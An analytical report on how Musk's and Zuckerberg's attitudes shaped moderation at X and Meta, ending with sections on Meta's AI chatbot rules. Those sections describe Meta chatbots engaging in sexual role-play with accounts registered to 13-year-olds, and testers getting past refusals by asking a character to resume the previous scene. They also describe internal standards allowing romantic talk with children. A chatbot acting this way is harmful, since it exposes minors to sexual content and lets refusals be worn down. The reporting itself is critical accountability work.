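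The rise began shortly before the sale, while Twitter's previous managers still ran the site, which makes it the most interesting evidence on the effect of Musk's words. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users expected him to permit more. If so, that expectation changed their behaviour before he had any authority over the rules or the staff. But the election campaign was also under way, and the study had no comparison platform that could separate its effect from that of users' expectations.

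The timing also suggests that Musk's words alone were not enough to cause the increase. He was already bidding for Twitter in April 2022 and had proposed looser moderation before the deal, but neither study reports a similar increase that spring. Perhaps users paid attention to his views only once he seemed certain to take control. If so, they were responding mainly to how they expected the rules to be enforced, and less to a famous man's approval.

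On 6 January 2025, Musk used the slur that the researchers had dropped from their list in a reply to Joni Askola, a Finnish researcher. Benton and Peterka-Benton (2025), in *Use of the slur “retard” triples on X*, found that posts containing the word rose by 207.5% over the next two days. They counted 312,642 such posts from 31 December to 8 January.

The researchers describe no change to X's rules or features that week, so Musk's post is a plausible trigger. However, the count includes people who quoted the word to criticise him, and Google searches for it rose too, which suggests that much of the increase was discussion of the news. Meta also announced looser speech rules at about the same time. Tracking a slur that Musk had not used could have shown whether he made people more abusive in general or only drew attention to one word. The data end too early to show whether the effect lasted.

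### X's claim that fewer people saw hate speech

Musk, by contrast, said on 23 November 2022 that views of hate speech had initially spiked but had since fallen below their level before the sale. On 2 December he wrote that they "continue to decline, despite significant user growth!" X later called its approach "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning that it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people.

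This is consistent in principle with the researchers' counts, because total views can fall while the number of posts rises by half if the platform hides the posts well enough. The researchers had no data on views before the sale, so they used likes as a substitute. In the 2023 data, posts with more views tended to have more likes, with a correlation of 0.61.

Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70% after the sale, from 4,158 to 7,066 a week. This makes a large fall in views of these posts unlikely, at least on average over the whole period. Each hateful post also received slightly more likes than before, 2.7 compared with 2.4, although successful hiding should have reduced the number. The paper gives the increase in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply about 32%. All three figures are smaller than the increase for hateful posts.

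Musk did not say how the company had identified hate speech. X's definition may differ from the researchers', since X has treated "cisgender", a standard term for people who are not transgender, as a slur. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X told the Australian regulator that, as of May 2023, it had run no tests on its recommendation systems to reduce the risk of their amplifying hateful conduct. Yet X's policy relies on those same systems to keep hateful posts out of sight.

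### Fewer staff, slower responses

A 50% rise in the hateful posts left on the site could mean that users posted more of them or that staff removed fewer. If staff removed fewer, they may no longer have been able to get through the work, or they may have become more lenient with the cases they reached.

Twitter's capacity certainly fell. Hickey and colleagues note that most of the staff who remained after the first firings were laid off or resigned within a month. The best figures come from Australia, where the eSafety Commissioner can legally require companies to explain how they deal with online harm. The Commissioner sent X a legal notice about online hate on 21 June 2023. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) summarises X's answers, which covered January 2022 to May 2023.

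| Measure | Change after the sale |
|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety, worldwide | Down 80% |
| Content moderators employed directly by the company | Down 52% |
| Trust and safety staff in Asia and the Pacific | Down 45% |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | Down 78% |
| Median time to respond to reports about tweets | Up 20% |
| Median time to respond to reports about direct messages | Up 75% |

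Responses to reports about tweets slowed by much less than the loss of half the directly employed moderators would suggest. Contractors or software may have taken over some of the work, users may have sent fewer reports, or staff may have spent less time on each case. Responses to reports about direct messages slowed more. According to eSafety, the company relied entirely on users' reports to find hateful conduct in direct messages, so software could not make up for missing staff by catching violations first. The difference between the two delays therefore fits lost capacity better than a general loss of interest in enforcement.

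Response times don't measure how reviewers decide complaints. A reviewer could achieve a short median response time by dismissing every complaint within a minute. To measure reviewers' willingness to act on complaints, X would need them to judge old cases again.

The little evidence from the first days suggests that safety staff were still willing to enforce the rules. Although Musk had promised looser moderation, Roth's team removed 1,500 accounts and, according to Roth, nearly eliminated views of the slurs in question. But Roth was a senior manager defending his department's record, so he had an interest in describing the trouble as brief and under control, and outsiders could not check his numbers.

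Roth resigned in November and wrote in the New York Times that month that a company whose owner makes policy by personal decree has little need for a department that develops it on principle. He objected more to how Musk made decisions than to any particular rule. His essay is weak evidence about the reviewers who stayed, because it explains only one senior manager's departure. Some of them may have agreed with Musk, and others may not have been able to afford to leave.

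Over the following weeks Musk also changed what the remaining staff had to enforce. Twitter restored Donald Trump's account and dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation. Even a strict reviewer who then left a false claim about vaccines online was following the new policy. Twitter also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside organisations that advised it on moderation. The Council's members did not review posts, so Twitter lost their advice but no reviewing capacity. Staff and users could easily have taken this as a sign that Musk placed little value on such advice.

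### What trust and safety workers say

Interviews can reveal attitudes that company figures do not. For *The end of trust and safety?*, the University of Washington study quoted earlier, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed people working in the field. They concluded that layoffs, restructuring, political attacks and changing executive priorities were together undermining the profession. One of the 20 participants in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) said that a chief executive is "incentivized to maximize shareholder value" and will do the right thing only if doing so also maximizes that value.

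That participant was describing incentives that would exist even if every executive spoke respectfully about safety. After workshops with 33 moderation practitioners, Blackwell (2025) similarly argues in *Content Moderation Futures* that companies put new technology and rapid growth ahead of trust and safety. If she is right, an executive's public contempt may mostly result from priorities the company already had, and staff would have faced much the same pressure from a more tactful boss.

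Many of these workers still seem to care about the rules. *Trust and Safety*, another interview study, found that staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs properly. A lack of authority is a separate problem from a lack of capacity or willingness, because a manager may have enough reviewers and want to remove a kind of post but be unable to get permission.

In July 2025 Platformer asked why no trust and safety leader had publicly resigned over recent policy reversals, and dozens of readers replied. Many worried that no other company would hire them if they spoke out, especially while the whole industry was cutting jobs. Some mentioned the harassment Roth had suffered after he left Twitter. Others thought they had no leverage, or that they could protect users only by arguing quietly inside the company. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking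 out* (2025) quotes a former worker at a large platform who said colleagues wanted "to make things better" but were "the cogs".

People who answer a newsletter about trust and safety, or volunteer for an interview, are probably more committed than average. A reviewer who has stopped bothering with borderline cases has little reason to come forward. A March 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press comes closest to describing how willingness might fade. It describes teams that know about a harm they could reduce but collectively choose to ignore it, and whose members don't challenge the decision because that would put them at odds with colleagues. Enforcement would weaken in such a team even if every member still privately supported the rule.

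This research covers the industry in general, and none of it compares decisions before and after an executive's remark, so it cannot show what happened at X. It does make low morale among reviewers less likely to be the whole explanation, because most of the complaints are about jobs, money and permission, which executives control directly.

Other executives may have been more receptive to Musk's views than his own staff were. Jackson writes that Musk's cuts at Twitter began a trend, with other companies soon reducing their own safety teams. Twitter lost users and advertisers at first, but by mid-2025 there was some evidence that advertisers were returning, so a rival could have concluded that the losses were bearable. However, technology companies were also cutting jobs of every kind after the pandemic boom, and conservative politicians had spent years attacking moderation as censorship,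 so many of the safety cuts at other companies might have happened even if Musk had never bought Twitter.

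## Meta's loosened speech rules of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, published a video in which he criticised the company's safeguards and announced looser ones. Meta's users therefore had no time to react to his criticism alone, whereas Twitter's users had at least two days to react to their new owner before any written rule changed.

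### What Zuckerberg said and what changed

In the video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Zuckerberg said that Meta's enforcement now involved "too many mistakes and too much censorship". He called the company's fact-checkers "too politically biased" and its restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse". But he described drugs, terrorism and child exploitation as "legitimately bad stuff" that Meta would still work hard to remove.

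| Safeguard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Outside fact-checkers assessed misleading posts | Users write and rate notes that add context |
| Hateful conduct policy | No calling people mentally ill for being gay or transgender | Such claims allowed |
| Automated filters | Searched for any violation | Search for illegal and severe violations, and act on others only after a user's report |
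| Confidence needed to remove a post | Lower | "Much higher" |

Zuckerberg acknowledged the downside of the last two changes: "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff." A filter with a higher confidence threshold wrongly removes fewer posts but misses more violations. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that the cut in automated scanning might matter more than any other change on the list.

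The new hateful conduct policy kept some bans, including those on Holocaust denial and mocking the victims of hate crimes. Pringle (2025) reported in *Meta staffers reportedly furious after Mark Zuckerberg’s hate speech update* that Meta justified the exception for mental illness by pointing to political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender people.

### Why this case cannot isolate the signal

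Someone who called gay people mentally ill on Facebook on 8 January may have been emboldened by Zuckerberg's video, or may just have known that the rules now allowed it. A reviewer who left the post up was only following the rules, as reviewers were after Twitter dropped its COVID-19 policy. Comparing borderline cases with obvious ones, which worked for the traffic police, can't separate the effect of Zuckerberg's attitude from that of the new rules either. We would expect staff to be more lenient in minor cases if his contempt had affected them, but Meta had also told them to be.

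Other events add to the difficulty. Zuckerberg said Meta would start recommending political posts again, so more people would see them and argue in the comments. Donald Trump returned to office less than two weeks after the video. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had just replaced his head of global policy, Nick Clegg, with a former Republican White House official and given a board seat to Dana White, a close friend of Trump.

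According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin*, the new hate speech policy applied worldwide immediately, while the other major changes initially affected only the United States. Comparing trends in the United States with those elsewhere could therefore help estimate the effect of the filters. The comparison would not isolate the effect of the video, because people in other countries could watch it too. Meta's headline prevalence figures also do not separate the United States from other countries.

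An effect of Zuckerberg's attitude would be easier to detect in the enforcement of rules he still supported. If staff had concluded that he no longer cared about safety in general, enforcement against child exploitation might have weakened too. Meta reports child exploitation material to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It sent over 2 million reports in the last quarter of 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025), and over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025. The quarterly number then recovered to over 2 million and reached 2.6 million by the end of the year. The brief dip is weak evidence of a general loss of effort, since the total also depends on how much of this material people share and how well software detects it.

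### How staff reacted

Many employees objected to the hateful conduct policy within days. 404 Media's *‘It’s Total Chaos Internally at Meta Right Now’* drew on internal posts and interviews with five current employees. One employee wrote on Workplace, Meta's internal message board, "I am LGBT and Mentally Ill", and said they were taking time off. Another employee, whom Pringle also quotes, wrote: "I wish I could resign in protest, but I’ve already resigned." A third said the discussion was full of dissent, apart from one manager who repeated Zuckerberg's argument.

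Meta removed some other internal criticism in the same week. 404 Media's *Facebook Deletes Internal Employee Criticism of New Board Member Dana White* reported that the human resources team had deleted posts about White, along with some posts asking why the others had been removed. A spokesperson told HR Brew (2025) that other posts, both critical and supportive, had stayed up. Although the deletions concerned a board member rather than the speech rules, they could easily have made employees more careful about criticising either. A later decline in protest would therefore not show that staff had come to accept the rules.

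The discontent seems to have lasted for months among some people who had worked on safeguards. In June the Financial Times, citing dozens of unnamed sources, said liberal-leaning employees who had tried to strengthen the safeguards "were left reeling". MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, quoted the article to mock those employees.

Zuckerberg had also criticised the reviewers, at least implicitly. He said he was moving US content review to Texas, where there would be "less concern about the bias of our teams". Platformer pointed out that Meta already had reviewers in Texas and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, set the policies. Any later resignations among the Californian staff would be hard to interpret, because people often leave a job when it moves to another state.

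None of this reporting identifies a reviewer who refused to apply the new policy, resigned over it or secretly enforced the old one. The most prominent person to leave was Mark Lemley, an outside lawyer defending Meta in a lawsuit, who had no part in reviewing posts. Wired's *‘Neo-Nazi Madness’* (2025) reported that he dropped the company as a client over what he saw as its descent into "toxic masculinity".

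The employees who protested wanted stricter rules than Zuckerberg did. If they had resisted the looser rules, they would probably have removed too much content, and Meta would have counted the extra removals as mistakes. Meta's mistakes in the US fell sharply, so widespread resistance is unlikely. The drop doesn't rule out resistance by a few people, because their decisions would be too few to notice among the millions that software makes.

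### Meta's case: fewer wrongful removals

Meta's mistaken removals were a serious problem. It removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that, leaving out large spam attacks, one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That would mean at least 200,000 wrongful removals a day. People can lose an argument, an audience or an entire account this way, and those who never broke a rule have good reason to call it censorship.

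Some of them belonged to the groups that the safeguards were meant to protect. EFF, a digital civil liberties group, was encouraged that Meta had recognised the errors of automated moderation, and noted reports that such errors had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped that Meta would loosen restrictions for everyone, and not only on contentious US political topics. Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, later testified that Jewish users had lost posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism.

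Free-speech advocates supported the broader change too. FIRE, a US free-speech group, said the change closely followed its own 2024 recommendations. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised the looser policies and the effort to reduce mistakes, and argued that the old policies had restricted important social speech.

To reduce mistakes, Meta switched off error-prone automated systems, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content. It reported that mistakes in the US had halved by the end of March 2025. By August, they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

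As Social Media Today observed, part of this improvement would have happened even if Meta had become no more accurate. A company that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy also makes half as many wrongful removals. A better measure of accuracy is precision, Meta's term for the share of removals that are correct. The December 2024 estimate implies precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92%, respectively, by mid-2026.

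If these estimates are comparable, Meta has become somewhat more accurate, but US mistakes fell mostly because it removed less. People whose posts stayed up still benefited. There were still 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

### Why removals fell

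Facebook acted on 5.8 million hateful posts in the last quarter of 2024. The number fell to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By the third quarter of 2025 it was 1.2 million, 79% lower than in the last quarter of 2024.

In July 2026 an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Good for a plausible explanation of that 79% fall. He replied, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. But he said that relying on users' reports led to fewer wrongful removals than automated searching.

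Wrongful removals probably cannot explain most of the fall. If two in ten of the original 5.8 million removals were mistakes, the top of Meta's estimate for all its rules, then eliminating mistakes and changing nothing else would still have left about 4.6 million removals. The remaining drop of 3.4 million must have another cause, unless the hate filters were far less accurate than Meta's other filters.

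Removals of hateful posts on Facebook probably fell because the new policy allowed some of these posts and Meta stopped looking for others, though users might have posted fewer. Good agreed that some violations may stay up because nobody reports them, and said that Meta was monitoring this carefully. Users' reports did not make up for the loss of automated removals. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while users' reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

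### What Meta's prevalence figures can show

Meta prefers to judge its safeguards by prevalence, the estimated share of views that went to violating content. Reviewers label samples of content, and Meta publishes the estimate as a range. Because prevalence counts views and not posts, one popular video can affect it more than thousands of comments that hardly anyone reads.

Meta says that the prevalence of hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025, although leaving up millions more hateful posts should have increased the views they received. Perhaps the filters had mostly been removing posts that few people would have seen. The narrower policy would also have hidden part of any increase. For example, a post calling gay people mentally ill counted towards prevalence in December 2024 but not a month later. SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that the reported figures therefore probably understate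 the less severe kinds of harm.

The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this to a spike in March in posts that broke its rules. It said another increase in the third quarter was largely due to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples.

Violent and graphic content, which includes images of injury and death, increased much more. In February 2025 Meta said it had seen no "meaningful impact" on prevalence from its new approach. Six months later it acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes had increased views of violent content on Facebook.

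| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for labelling samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automated detection |
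| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

By mid-2026, the reported share was about three times its level before the announcement. Actual views of violent content probably rose by less, because the labelling procedures also changed in 2025, which makes earlier and later figures hard to compare. Another change in method may affect the 2026 figures, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would start using AI to help measure prevalence. Meta could resolve much of the uncertainty about both hate speech and violent content by relabelling old and new samples under the same rules and procedures.

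### Outside counts of abuse

The largest outside study found much more abuse of politicians. For its June 2026 report *Safety Off*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, and classified them with two of OpenAI's language models. Manual checks found the classifications about 79% accurate. The counts below come from Ynet, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

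| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Change as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | Up about 65% |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | Up about 70% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | None |

The number of threats quadrupled, but much of that increase came from people commenting more. Meta had started to recommend political content again, and a new administration was prompting political arguments. The share of comments that were bullying did not change, but the shares containing threats or hatred rose, so the larger number of comments does not explain the whole increase. Weaker filters or angrier politics could explain the rest. The total matters as well as the rate, because lawmakers receive all 7,600 threats regardless of how many other comments are posted.

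An earlier study, ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025), has the same problem. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, used software to classify 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. Antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30. But the total number of comments rose eightfold, so the antisemitic share did not grow and may have fallen.

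ADL concluded that Meta was relaxing all its moderation. That alone could hardly have caused the eightfold rise, because Meta would previously have had to remove about seven in every eight such comments. The rise also began on 4 February, four weeks after Zuckerberg's video and the new hate policy. A change in what Facebook recommended, or the political news of those weeks, would better explain the timing.

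Meta questioned the conclusions of *Safety Off* and cited its own stable figures for hate speech. The two sets of numbers are compatible, because thirty thousand hateful comments would barely affect a measure based on every view on Facebook but could make a large difference to the politicians who received them. Ynet reports that many of the comments quoted in the report disappeared from Facebook shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, they presumably broke even the looser rules, and had stayed up for most of a year.

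In another test, ADL researchers reported hateful and extremist content to Instagram, and in April 2026 ADL said that Instagram had failed to remove 93% of it. This matters because Meta's new system depends on reports. ADL blamed the 2025 changes for the result, but its own earlier work makes that doubtful. In September 2024 it had found that Facebook and Instagram acted on none of the antisemitic content it reported through ordinary accounts. The two tests may have used different material, but they give no sign that Meta handled reports well before Zuckerberg's announcement.

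In a survey by the campaign group UltraViolet, 72% of 7,000 active users said they had seen more hate against protected groups, and over 25% said they had been direct targets of hate or harassment (*New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*, 2025). Most respondents were women or LGBTQ people, so the results do not represent Meta's users in general, and there was no earlier survey for comparison. 77% also felt less safe expressing themselves freely, the opposite of what Zuckerberg had promised. His words could have contributed to that feeling directly, because someone who hears that a company has relaxed its protections may post less even before seeing more abuse.

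## How Meta's chief executive shaped its chatbot rules

Zuckerberg announced Meta's looser speech rules himself in a video, making it clear that the decision was his. Meta wrote its AI chatbot rules in private, but journalists and a lawsuit later revealed internal records that partly connect his preferences to a written rule and a product.

Meta's chatbots include Meta AI, the general assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and many characters that users create for others to talk to. People often use them for friendship or romance. The disputed safeguards determine how far a chatbot may go in romantic or sexual conversation, and with whom.

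### A complaint about caution

Zuckerberg's first reported intervention came in 2023, after contestants at the hacker conference Defcon tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals, but it was also more boring, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta loosened the chatbots' limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give teenagers access to sexual role-play and adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors.

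The word "boring" is the newspaper's, and staff heard about Zuckerberg's complaint only through their managers. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards, so his part in the decision is disputed. The exception itself is much better documented, since Meta was still offering romantic role-play to adults in 2025.

### What the New Mexico records contain

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for failing to protect children on its platforms. He won access to chatbot records only in November 2025. Meta had objected that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible", according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Some of the records became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters described them in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The state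 chose which ones to cite, and Zuckerberg wrote none of them. Everything in them about his views comes from colleagues summarising a meeting or repeating what they had heard.

In January 2024, shortly before or around the time the companions came out, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to offering adults romantic characters who were under 18. Sinha did not think making and marketing them was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them.

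Zuckerberg apparently agreed on that point. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted in the court papers reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance and to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

On other points he wanted looser rules. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to present its approach around "general principles of choice and non-censorship". He also wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.

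These two records are compatible. Together they show an executive who wanted a firm limit on explicit talk with younger teenagers and fewer limits elsewhere. But neither shows what a 16-year-old could do, or whether a 13-year-old could have a romantic conversation that wasn't explicit. Parental controls would have let families decide these questions.

Safety staff asked for parental controls, but the leaders of the generative AI group refused, "stating Mark decision", according to a March 2024 exchange between two employees. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". The exchange also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow people under 18 to use.

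The refusal is documented, but Zuckerberg's responsibility for it is inferred. Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026), a post on a technology blog, distinguishes between evidence that he rejected the controls and evidence that unnamed employees said he had. Managers who want to end an argument have a reason to invoke the chief executive. This would be easier if everyone at the company already expected him to prefer fewer limits, so his known attitude could have helped defeat the proposal even if he never considered it. The employee who told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk may have acted on a similar guess about what Musk wanted.

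Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also objected in an email. He worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for."

Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that even the chosen records showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. That fairly describes the February message, but it does not explain why the safety staff failed to get parental controls. Meta also said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*), but the staff had wanted parents to be able to switch the feature off.

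In autumn 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg scolded managers for moving too slowly on humanlike chatbots and asked why the bots needed such strict conversational limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," employees recalled him saying. He initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companion bots to older teenagers. Safety-minded staff kept lobbying and recruited more senior executives, and late in the year he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from characters created by users. The newspaper based its account of that approval on employees and documents from the time.

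The safety staff in these accounts kept asking for stricter rules after being told that they were too cautious, but they lacked the authority to impose them. Many of the trust and safety workers interviewed in other studies described the same problem. Staff who objected are the most likely to have left a written record, so the accounts contain little evidence about colleagues who gave up or agreed with Zuckerberg.

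### The Content Risk Standards

In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages under the title "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Global News carried the Reuters report under the headline *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Staff and contractors used the standards to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots, so a permissive passage could affect both what a model learned to do and how people later judged its replies.

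| Subject | Acceptable under the standards | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or "sensual" conversation | Sexual descriptions of children under 13 |
| Race and other protected characteristics | Some demeaning statements, including an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False information | An invented story about a real person's health, if labelled untrue | Definitive medical, legal or financial advice |
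| Violent images | Adults, including elderly people, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |
| Sexualised images of a celebrity | A comic substitute, such as the singer Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish | Nude or topless images |

The standards described what Meta would tolerate, with a warning that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Their strictness varied by subject. A chatbot had to refuse outright a request for a nude picture of Taylor Swift, for example, but the rules on romance were far more permissive.

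After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with children. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. But he acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to release the new version. A Meta representative explained the removed passages slightly differently to Engadget, saying they were hypotheticals and not actual policy.

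The claim of an error is hard to accept without more evidence. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote in a letter to Zuckerberg that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only after the Reuters report made them public. Still, the people who approved the 200-page document may not have read every example in it, so a mistake is possible.

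No published record connects Zuckerberg to the wording, so the link between his preferences and the written rule is inferred. The inference is reasonable for the passages on children. Those passages banned the most sexual content involving the youngest users but allowed a good deal of romantic conversation, which is roughly what someone might have written after hearing the views that colleagues attributed to him in February 2024. The March messages also show that staff were already building romantic chatbots for people under 18.

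If the Journal's account is right, Meta began making exceptions for romantic role-play after Defcon, so the February meeting probably continued an existing policy rather than producing the rule. The passage on race is even harder to trace to Zuckerberg, because the reported messages concern sex and romance. It resembles the looser speech rules of January 2025, but outsiders cannot tell which came first without dated versions of the chatbot rules.

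Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, requested the earlier and later versions of the standards and material that staff had prepared for senior leaders in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025). These documents could settle whether the meeting changed the passage. A draft from January 2024 would be especially useful. If it barred romantic conversations with children and a March draft allowed them, the meeting would be the obvious explanation, but if the two drafts were the same, the meeting could not have changed the passage.

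### How the chatbots behaved

The Journal's reporters tested the chatbots in hundreds of conversations over several months, beginning in January 2025. Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. Many user-created characters did the same, and some posed as minors in conversations with adults.

At first the chatbots often refused or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking the character to return to the previous scene. A test that recorded only the first reply would have made the chatbots look much stricter than they were with a persistent user.

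Meta called the testing manipulative and said the use it described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The reporters did set out to find failures, and their conversations show what the product would do but not how often real teenagers had similar conversations. Meta's own tests had found the same weakness, according to an employee who wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after a user claimed to be 13.

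That employee's note makes it difficult to blame the chatbots' behaviour entirely on the written rule or on Zuckerberg. If he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, the product was laxer than he had asked for. The role-play exception may have made his limit difficult to enforce. A model that will continue a sexual scene with an adult has to detect when the user is a child, and Meta AI routinely treated a tester's stated age as part of the story. If so, his wish for fewer restrictions took effect without the one restriction he supported. The behaviour is documented, but this explanation is an inference.

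In a 2023 contest at Defcon, Meta's chatbot was more cautious than its rivals. The Journal found that by 2025 Meta, unlike its main competitors, allowed its characters a full range of social interaction, including romantic role-play. We would expect this change if pressure from the top had made the chatbot less strict. However, the contest covered many kinds of misbehaviour and the Journal concentrated on sex, so comparing the two tests cannot show how much stricter the earlier chatbot was.

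Zuckerberg complained in private, and the Journal did not report his complaints until April 2025, so outside users could not have been responding to them before then. People still used the characters mainly for companionship, although Meta's product staff tried to steer them towards planning holidays, talking about sports and doing history homework. Zuckerberg promoted AI companionship in public that spring, telling a podcast that people without a therapist would have an AI, but he was praising the product and expressed no contempt for a safety rule. Before that spring, his influence on users must have come mainly through what Meta built, allowed and recommended to them.

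### Later restrictions and the trial

After the Journal shared its findings, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play. In tests shortly before publication, Meta AI still often continued such scenes when a user claimed to be underage. A restriction based on an account's registered age would not cover a child who had signed up as an adult.

Meta added more restrictions over the following months. The Decoder (2025) described interim limits that followed the Reuters report, and Fortune (2025) covered the company's announcements in October.

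| Date | Restriction for teenagers | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Zuckerberg approves a bar on characters created by users | Lobbying by staff and senior executives |
| By April 2025 | Meta AI refuses to go beyond kissing in role-play with teen accounts | The Journal's tests |
| After August 2025 | Only characters focused on education and creativity | The Reuters report |
| October 2025 | Limits modelled on PG-13 films extend to AI chats, and Meta announces parental controls | Lawsuits and criticism over AI companions |
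| January 2026 | Meta pauses all teen access to AI characters until new parental controls are ready | A trial due to start in February |

The ban that Zuckerberg approved in 2024 was apparently incomplete, because Meta was still restricting minors' access to characters with names such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" after the Reuters report. Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. The January 2026 pause went further than the parental controls staff had requested two years before, because it removed the characters even for teenagers whose parents would have allowed them.

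The order of events suggests that outside pressure did more than internal objections to tighten the rules, although it may only have hastened changes Meta already planned. A company can become stricter even if its chief executive's opinion stays the same. No record shows whether Zuckerberg changed his mind about parental controls or just accepted that refusing them had become too damaging.

Results of earlier safety tests also became public in February 2026, during the New Mexico trial. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that a product Meta had not launched failed to protect children. Such results are weak evidence about the strictness of chatbots already in use, because tests are meant to find failures before release. Whether the company then fixes or withholds the product is more telling.

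In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times through what it told young people, or failed to tell them, about the risks of its platforms. The jury imposed penalties of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards treatment and prevention. Together, the two sums were about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit, based on figures in Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

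The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also requires Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

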